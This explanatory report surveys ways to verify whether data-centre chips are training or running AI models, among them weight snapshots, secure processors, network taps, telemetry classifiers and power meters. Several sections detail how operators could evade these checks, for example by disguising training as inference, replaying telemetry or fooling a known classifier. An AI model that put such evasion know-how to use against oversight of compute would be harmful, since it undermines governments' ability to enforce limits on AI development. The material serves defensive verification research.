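# Can Chips or Firmware Tell AI Training from Inference?

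## How do training and inference differ on a chip, and why would a rule need to know?

Companies train and run AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. The same chips can do both jobs. Training produces or improves a model, and inference is the use of a finished model, such as to answer a user's question. Several proposals for governing AI would limit large-scale training but not inference. To enforce such a limit, a regulator has to find out which of the two a data centre is doing, even when the operator, the party that runs the chips, would prefer to hide it. The literature calls whoever does this checking the verifier, which could also be a rival state or an international body.

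### Forward pass, backward pass, update

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it behaves. To use the model, a chip takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplies by the weights layer by layer to predict the next token. Engineers call this the forward pass. When a chatbot answers a question, the chips run only forward passes, first over the question and then once for each token of the answer, and the weights don't change.

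Training starts with the same forward pass, but on text where the next token is already known. The software compares the model's prediction with that token and scores the error. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every weight, which describes how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats with new text. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into the same three phases and notes that the last two do not occur in inference.

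Training changes a model's weights to make it perform better. Inference uses a model to produce outputs without changing its weights.

### What the difference looks like in hardware

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. In a forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights, so that they can be updated, and on each layer's inputs, so that the same can be done for the layer before. Each of these calculations is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter and the whole training step takes 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives these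 figures. The derivation leaves out attention, which relates tokens to one another, but for a large model attention takes more arithmetic than the rest only in texts longer than about 64,000 tokens.

Llama 3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 420 billion operations per token to train and about 140 billion to run. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates that this would take about 44 days on 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

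The 6-to-2 ratio is of limited use to a verifier because power meters and activity counters don't count tokens. An inference cluster that handles three times as many tokens as a training cluster does the same amount of arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also notes that a chip draws more power while it processes a prompt than while it generates the answer, because memory speed limits it in the second stage. A service that mostly processes long documents will therefore keep its chips busier than one that mostly generates text.

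Training and inference differ more in how much memory they need. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a 2023 guide from an open research group, lists what a common training setup must store. The setup uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and an optimizer called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the items take up the following amounts of memory.

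| Held in chip memory | Bytes per parameter | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB | none |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | none |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB | none |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB | none |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB | 140 GB |

Training holds about 1.1 terabytes in memory, compared with 140 gigabytes for inference. Training must also keep activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, for use in the backward pass. In the Llama example, these add 20.9 terabytes because the chips process 4 million tokens at a time.

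These totals can vary, though. By EleutherAI's figures, an optimizer that stores its averages in 8 bits cuts the 16 bytes to 10. Inference also needs working memory, because the chips keep intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Based on Llama 3-70B's published dimensions, a conversation of 8,192 tokens stored at 16 bits takes about 2.7 gigabytes, so about 365 such conversations at once would fill as much memory as the training state in the table. Operators also spread a training run over many chips. The How To Scale Your Model example, which assumes an optimizer that uses somewhat less memory, totals 21.6 terabytes. Divided among 8,960 chips, that is 2.4 gigabytes per chip, and each chip has 96 gigabytes.

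The third difference is in the traffic between chips. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. After every step they have to pool their gradients, or the copies would drift apart. At 2 bytes each, one full set of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes. Groups of chips doing inference don't need this exchange, because each can answer its own users. What passes in and out is mostly tokens, a few kilobytes for a long answer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, while large-scale training takes thousands. The gap in traffic can be narrower, though, because images and video need far more bandwidth than text, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

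These differences are typical, but an operator can often blur them with some sacrifice. Scher and Thiergart think the sacrifice may be small, since a state could make its training 20% slower so that it resembled inference and would hardly notice the loss. They are equally doubtful about numerical precision, another sign researchers have suggested.

Training changes a model's weights and inference does not, which is the only difference between them that holds by definition. If someone copied the weights out of a chip's memory twice, an hour apart, the copies would match exactly under inference and differ under training. But the weights are hard to get at. A GPU has no separate instruction for training. It multiplies matrices in both cases, and nothing in its memory labels one block of numbers as weights and another as a user's conversation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit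 (2023) proposes having chips log samples of the weights they hold, but concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell a training job even from unrelated scientific computing. Some newer methods of building models also alternate between training and inference so closely that the definition becomes awkward to apply.

### Why rules single out training

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, gives a historical reason for rules to target training: for a time, models got their capabilities from training, though the survey treats that period as passing. Shavit adds a practical reason. Training an advanced model takes hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so only sizeable organisations can do it, and they leave a physical trail. But anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.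 To police that, governments would have to watch what people do on their own computers, which Shavit rules out on ethical grounds.

Switching off the chips would stop all training, but people would also lose the use of existing models, some of which may by then support critical services. The proposals try to avoid this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using today's AI. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Monitors there would first have to establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

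The Llama example shows why that first step matters. At the speed given above, the 8,960 chips would pass 10^22 operations in under two hours and 10^24 in about a week. The same chips could serve Llama 3-70B to the public for years, at the same number of operations per day, without breaking the treaty. Proposed limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include a numerical limit, with outright bans beginning anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A verifier has to be able to recognise training under any of them.

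One such rule, a US executive order in force from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security and risk management practices. It relied on developers to report themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that seriously regulating training requires that authorities can detect it and that developers cannot hide it.

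Such rules would have limits even if detection were perfect. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as developers get more out of inference computation.

### Knowing where a chip is

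Much of the current policy effort goes into verifying where chips are, rather than whether they are used for training or inference. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. By one estimate, more than 450,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains the method his team found most cost-effective. Trusted servers exchange signals with the chip and time the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

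This can expose a chip that has left the country where it belongs, but a chip that is still there gives the same result whether it is training a model or serving one. Rahman and Tajdari make the same point about chip registries, arguing that an inventory is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

### The cloud company and the rival state

The difficulty of telling training from inference depends largely on who owns the hardware. Suppose first that a cloud company wants to know whether a customer is training a model on rented chips. The customer chooses the software but doesn't control the underlying operating system or the machines, so the company can trust its own instruments. It still has to interpret what they show. The customer may disguise a training job as something else, or split it among several cloud companies so that none hosts enough to pass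 a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari observe that the usual answer to splitting, adding the pieces together, works only if each company can recognise the piece on its own machines.

Now suppose that one state wants to know what a rival state is doing in a data centre the rival owns. The rival controls all the software, can open the servers, and can tamper with the chips' telemetry, meaning their own readings of power draw, temperature, memory use and the like. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. The verifier also has less leverage than a domestic regulator, which can fine or prosecute a company. States accept inspection when they gain something by it, as Russia and the United States did when they let each other inspect missiles under the START treaties.

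Shavit wants his design to work in both settings, and describes the operator as a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rule only if they can still appear compliant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise look for methods that work against states determined to conceal a violation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose consent they need. A state can study satellite images or recruit whistleblowers alone, but it needs its rival's permission to send inspectors. Methods that rely on reports from the chips themselves require an agreement that binds the manufacturers.

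### Firmware, secure boot and attestation

Chip-based proposals rely on a few security features. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, and the manufacturer usually signs it cryptographically. Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, so there is precedent for using it to restrict what a chip does. Secure boot makes the chip refuse to load firmware without a valid signature at start-up. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a device about which firmware or software it is running, which a verifier can check remotely.

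These features establish which software is present but do not by themselves reveal what an operator does with it, since the same approved firmware will run a forward pass or a full training step. To help tell training from inference, the firmware would have to record or restrict something that differs between them. The features are also weaker where a verifier would most want them, when someone has unlimited physical access to the chip. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that such a person can defeat both the chip's attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware. He hopes later inspection will reveal the tampering, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. He also raises the possibility that the manufacturer colludes with the operator and signs firmware containing a back door.

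### Three tests for a method

A method for telling training from inference must first be accurate on the ordinary workloads of honest operators. If it misjudges even 1% of honest readings, a verifier who reads each of 10,000 chips once a day will get about 100 wrong answers a day.

It also has to work when the operator cheats. Good results on ordinary workloads are weak evidence of this, because a cheating operator can choose the workload and may be able to edit the readings. Protection depends on whether the operator can disguise training and how much efficiency is lost by doing so. If hiding a training run made it ten times slower, that might be enough to deter cheating, but a state would readily accept a 20% slowdown.

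A method for telling them apart also has to keep the operator's weights, training data, code and run settings secret. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a government would guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors could tell training from inference with today's technology if they could read all the code on a cluster and confirm that it was the code actually running, but few operators would give them that access.

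## Can logs and recomputation prove what a cluster was used for?

An inspector who is not allowed to read an operator's code can still check records that the operator could not have faked. Shavit's 2023 design uses this idea: each chip occasionally logs a trace of the model it holds, the operator keeps the evidence that explains those traces, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. A registry of chip owners is meant to stop the operator from training on hardware that nobody inspects.

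### From snapshot to inspection

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the firmware in Shavit's design pauses the chip, copies its slice to storage that the operator controls, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly change if a single digit of the copy changed, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

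The firmware also has to find the weights, since different programs keep them in different parts of memory. The operator could declare where they are, and the chip could log the compiled code so that inspectors can check the declaration later. A stricter option is to let chips run only code that the verifier has examined and signed, much as Apple does with iPhone apps.

A slice of weights does not by itself show how it was produced, so the operator keeps a training transcript of every run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals. Each copy may take up terabytes. The same data and settings lead to nearly the same weights, and a slice has millions or billions of values, so an unrelated run would not produce it by chance. Operators have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a slice from a small run can look just like a slice from a large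 one.

Inspectors visit the data centre or have the sampled chips brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number against the registry to confirm that the operator has not secretly sold it. They then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator must supply a matching transcript for every hash.

The registry would begin at the factories, fewer than two dozen of which could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Monitors would follow each wafer from there through cutting and packaging to the buyer. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chips. Chip smuggling into China shows that today's tracking falls far short of this. Shavit also concedes that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

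### How many chips to inspect

A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit calculates how many chips they must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1−p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

- **s** is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- **p** is the desired probability of catching the run.
- **H** is the size of run that the verifier wants to catch, in operations.
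- **a** is the number of operations one chip can do in a day.
- **T** is the length of the run in days.
- **C** is the number of chips the operator owns.
- **f** is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- **Tm** is the length of the monitoring period in days.

In one of Shavit's examples, an operator owns 100,000 H100 chips and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run would occupy at least 314 chips for a year. A chip picked at random has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those involved will have saved at least one within a 30-day monitoring period, so the chance of picking a chip with a snapshot from the run is 0.30%. The verifier would need to inspect 771 chips to reach a 90% chance of finding one, or about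 63 every 30 days over the year.

The operator gains little by stretching the run over more time on fewer chips, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that the chance of escape rises by less than 5%. The calculation assumes that every chip works at full speed, whereas a real run would need more chips and so be easier to catch.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. For the same 100,000 chips, the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 operations would require about 7,600 inspections a year. Several operators could also pool their chips so that each contributed only a small part of the run. If a government organised this, the verifier would have to sample the country's chips, or the world's, as if they had a single owner. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For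 comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, H. Only snapshots taken after the first H operations are incriminating, because before that point the operator could still have stopped short of the threshold. The formula assumes that the run continues for another H operations and produces enough of these snapshots. A verifier who wants to catch every run that reaches the legal limit can set H at half that limit, but this requires about twice as many inspections.

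### Is the transcript the true one?

A matching hash shows that the operator has handed over the right weights, but not how it produced them. An operator could claim that a snapshot contains only the random starting values of a run that had not yet begun. It could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the limit. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them.

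The verifier could check the rest of the transcript by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much computation as the original. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues published a technique called Proof-of-Learning that takes less. The verifier picks a few pairs of consecutive model copies from the transcript, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the recorded one. Other researchers then found ways to forge transcripts that pass this check.

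Shavit needs a stronger protocol because Proof-of-Learning was designed to settle who owns a model. Its expected forger was a thief who had the finished weights but not the history of the run. A cheating operator knows the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to fake a different one. A satisfactory protocol would accept nearly all true transcripts, be quick for the verifier to run, and make forgery as expensive as possible. Shavit left finding one to future work.

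He offers partial defences. If the chip logs a hash of the data and settings before training starts, the operator cannot choose different data later to fit a snapshot. This doesn't work in reinforcement learning, where the run itself generates the data. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger cannot prepare for all of them. To protect the operator's secrets, both sides would run the tests on a small, isolated cluster that they both trust.

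Later research has made more progress on the related problem that computers don't always give the same answer twice. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences grow over a training run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that inference is affected too, because the same prompt can get different answers even when the software always picks the most probable token. If a verifier allows for such differences, a forger can hide false results among them.

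Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several attempts to remove or measure this noise. One system, Verde, fixes the order of operations so that different Nvidia GPUs produce identical results. Another, DiFR, tests statistically whether an output came from the claimed model. Cankaya's own software imitates the rounding of the original chip. He argues that it can repeat inference exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the weights, how the model was split between chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters.

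Most of this work concerns inference, and a training run has far more steps in which errors can build up. Repeating a run exactly would also solve only part of Shavit's problem. The verifier could reject any transcript that was slightly off, but a second transcript might still lead to exactly the same weights.

### What the design does with inference

In Shavit's system, the firmware can take snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory whether the chip is training a model or running a finished one. The operator then has to trace those weights to a declared training run. If that run was legal, it doesn't matter which job the chip was doing at the time, and the system doesn't try to determine it.

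This avoids having to recognise training from its outward signs, but many operators serve models that someone else trained, so they have no transcript to show. The verifier would need a transcript from the original developer or a list of models it had already approved.

Chips also run jobs that involve no AI model, such as climate simulation, so the operator has no weights to explain. The firmware cannot reliably tell training apart from such jobs, so Shavit concluded that some chips would have to stay exempt from monitoring until someone found a way to do this. He also wanted exemptions for teaching and small-scale research. The system could then show only that no illegal training took place on the monitored chips. An operator with enough exempt chips could train on those, so a verifier would have to press for fewer exemptions over time.

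### A secure processor beside each chip

Later designs put more of the checking into hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would monitor it. Many such processors could combine their records into a signed statement that a model took less than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

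*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar reports, along with encrypted links that could limit how many chips work together. It concludes that protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, still needs research.

Baker and colleagues propose a related scheme in which the operator, when loading a job, declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The firmware could use this to locate them. But the declaration could be false, and a cheating operator could build a cluster that mixes chips that follow the scheme with chips that don't.

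### Can rivals trust the same chip?

All these designs need a processor that both sides trust. Petrie and colleagues would make theirs open source and have every party monitor its production. They are confident that some version of it is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on the idea. An open design shows what a chip's engineers intended, but the factory may have made something else. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple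 chips. A guarantee processor that monitors an AI chip would be much more complex. New AI hardware also takes years to reach data centres, and he wants something that governments could install in weeks or months.

The nuclear record is a strong reason not to rely on shared chips for an agreement between hostile states. It matters less for a government that regulates its own companies, because it may be willing to trust a domestic manufacturer. Cankaya's alternative still requires each side to trust its own equipment, and it needs guards, cameras and sensors to watch every data centre around the clock.

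### Taps, hashes and sampled recomputation

Cankaya would leave the AI chips alone and monitor the cables. The verifier surrounds a group of chips with a physical perimeter and installs network taps, devices that copy traffic, on every cable that crosses it. The system then works as follows:

1. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself.
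2. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the operator the same signal that the verifier receives, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. Some time later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes, and the operator must produce the traffic behind them.
4. That traffic goes into an isolated room in the operator's own building. It contains three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
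5. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the declared computation, and tests whether it was training or inference and whether the model was an approved one. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as the splitter, which consists of fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope.

The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the cluster. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. That may still be too many, because 0.1% of the computing power in a fleet of 200,000 H100s is 200 chips, which could do about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. If false records correspond to an equal share of the computing, the verifier would need about 10,000 checks to be confident that hidden training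 stayed below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

A check may also fail when nobody has cheated. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement, but if it excuses mismatches too easily, a cheater can blame the equipment. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the details open.

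Training is harder to monitor this way than inference, because monitoring it requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the internal cables that carry gradients and model copies. Those cables carry so much data that the taps could probably record only random samples.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that taps at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, not to prevent the work directly. An operator might still try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya thinks it more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 years. But the same channel could carry about 60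 tokens of text a second, so an operator might train a model in secret, keep it in the data centre, and smuggle out its answers.

### Proof of one answer, and what else the chips did

Cryptography may eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. The announcement suggests such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The company had promised a prototype earlier, and *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reason to want one, because it would help them detect tampering by insiders.

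*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

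This is affordable for a verifier who checks only a sample. One H100 could prove about 9,000 such requests a day, three times the 3,000 needed for the 0.1% guarantee. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the cost of serving all 10,000.

But a proof about one answer doesn't show what the rest of the cluster is doing. An operator could serve the public from half its chips, provide a proof for every answer, and train a forbidden model on the other half. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish the problem of checking that declared work is what the operator says it is from the problem of ruling out undeclared work. FlashProve addresses only the first problem, and only for inference.

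To rule out undeclared work, a verifier has to account for the capacity that the declared work doesn't use. Cankaya suggests testing whether a machine has room for anything else by filling its memory with random data, then asking for pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. A machine that had deleted the data to make room for a hidden model would have to fetch the pieces from elsewhere, and the delay would reveal this. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would interrupt their normal work for tens of minutes.

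### What exists so far

Most of the individual techniques have some working precedent, but the complete systems are still designs.

| Method | Built or in use | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (Shavit) | Signed firmware; registries for export control | Snapshot firmware; a reliable test for forged transcripts |
| Secure processors (Petrie and colleagues) | Encrypted, attested computing on some AI chips | The tamper-proof enclosure and guarantee processor |
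| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | Commercial taps, used by stock exchanges and telecoms companies | A version secure enough for rival states |
| Sampled recomputation (Cankaya) | Exact repetition of inference on a small model | The isolated room with three clusters |
| Memory tests (Cankaya) | Early experiments in wiping memory | A test that can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Proofs of inference (Pogorelec) | FlashProve, released as open-source code | Use in checking an agreement |

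The taps may be the quickest to complete. Cankaya and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Testers would then have to try to sneak data past it.

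## Can telemetry or power draw reveal hidden training?

GPUs already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, and cloud companies collect these readings to run their businesses. If this telemetry were enough to recognise training, a verifier could start with today's chips instead of waiting for tamper-proof enclosures or secure network taps.

### What a cloud company can see

Early proposals focused on ordinary cloud customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already hold most of the data needed to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much computation it has used. The companies keep billing records and basic technical data about their hardware, which they can check without opening the customer's code. They would need that code to answer more detailed questions, such as which data a customer trained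 on.

The paper used the 2023 US executive order, since repealed, as its case study. The order called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted these companies to check domestic customers too, and in some cases to refuse service. They argued that recognising training was feasible but did not test that claim, and they listed evasion among the unsolved problems.

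### Nine signals, once a second

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a large test that included attempts to evade detection. They used nine signals that Nvidia's management software reports without slowing the chip: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. None of these exposes the weights, the training data or the code.

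The researchers recorded the signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

They then trained a random forest classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, to label 30-second windows of telemetry as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of those that did not. It stayed accurate on GPU models that were missing from its data, provided the data covered a range of others. A classifier built with data from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

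The classifier needs data on how the signals change over time. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, which engineers often use to characterise a workload. Of 286 workloads that involved no training, 101 had a ratio within the range for training.

These are good results for an honest operator, but the sample of honest work did not include a service that answers many users at once, which is what a verifier would mostly find in an inference data centre. The false-positive rate for such a service could be higher or lower than 3%. Reinforcement learning is also missing from the types of run that the paper lists, which account for all 867 runs.

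### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari developed their disguises over five rounds. In each round they looked for ways to fool the current classifier, then trained a new classifier on the results. Once a classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real operator might invent a new disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested each classifier on one left out of its training data. The table gives the share of disguised training that each classifier caught.

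| Round | Type of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught by the new classifier without examples of that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
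| 4 | Disguising training on several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The result for several GPUs matters most for regulation, because a large training run uses thousands of them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this result to the traffic between chips, which gives the operator more to disguise. But they used at most eight GPUs, all in one server, while a large run spans many servers connected by a different kind of network. They expect training to remain distinctive at that scale but have not tested it.

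In the fifth round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The hardest disguise to catch was a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. Rahman and Tajdari describe this round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But an evader may not need to steal it, because they have released their own classifier, and a rival state could train a similar one and practise against it. The 43–87% is therefore a better guide than the 98.2% to what a verifier could expect from a determined state. Even the lower figures come from evaders who used only standard AI software, and custom low-level code might hide more.

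### How many alarms would be true?

Even at the classifier's ordinary error rates, most of its alarms would be false if hidden training were rare. Suppose that a verifier examines 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are hidden training, and that the error rates for 30-second windows apply to whole workloads. The classifier would flag 99 of the 100, but also 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. If one workload in 1,000 were hidden training, only about one alarm in 32 would be correct.

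Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but some legitimate services may resemble training and set off the alarm every day. The verifier could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. In the first example, half the alarms would be true only if the verifier cut the false-positive rate to 1% without missing any more training. These alarms can justify a closer look, such as recomputing a sample of the work, but they are far too weak to support an accusation.

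### Does energy use give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evaders face a physical limit because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can move that consumption around or train less, but cannot reduce it to the level of inference without giving up the weight updates. They suggest that energy will become a more important clue as evaders learn to hide the others.

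The argument holds for each token, but a power meter doesn't count tokens, so the verifier would also have to know how many tokens the operator served. Rahman and Tajdari recommend deploying a version of the classifier that ignores average power and instead uses rhythms and other patterns in the signals to separate training from inference.

Knowing how much work was served still leaves a large margin, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, showed with measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter outside the operator's control and an operator who really did all the work it declared. The energy cost of a single operation varies, so the verifier must allow for the most expensive honest explanation of the meter reading. If the operator actually did the work cheaply, the difference can power hidden work:

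H ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + E] / r_hidden

- **H** is the number of hidden operations.
- **D** is the number of declared operations.
- **r_high** and **r_low** are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation.
- **E** is the uncertainty about the energy used for anything other than computing.
- **r_hidden** is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.

On the A100, a declared operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about that work's energy use could hide operations equal to 0.90 of the chip's capacity (0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51), and the 41 watts of uncertainty about other power use could hide another 0.26. The total, 1.16, exceeds 1 because an A100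 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as the researchers expect of frontier training, the total would be 0.66.

These are upper limits, and an operator may not be able to reach them. In an actual attempt, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of a chip. They could lower the upper limit to 0.059 only by assuming that the verifier re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can rule out the kinds of hidden work that draw the least power. No verifier can yet get a trustworthy reading of the clock speed of a rival's chip. If an operator could hide 0.059 of each chip's work across 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the hidden work could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two days.

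A site's total power draw is even less informative. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that other large electricity users draw as much.

A fast enough power meter could instead be used to detect the rhythm of training. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging gradients about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pattern and designed a detector that tracks it as its speed changes. With at least two meter readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

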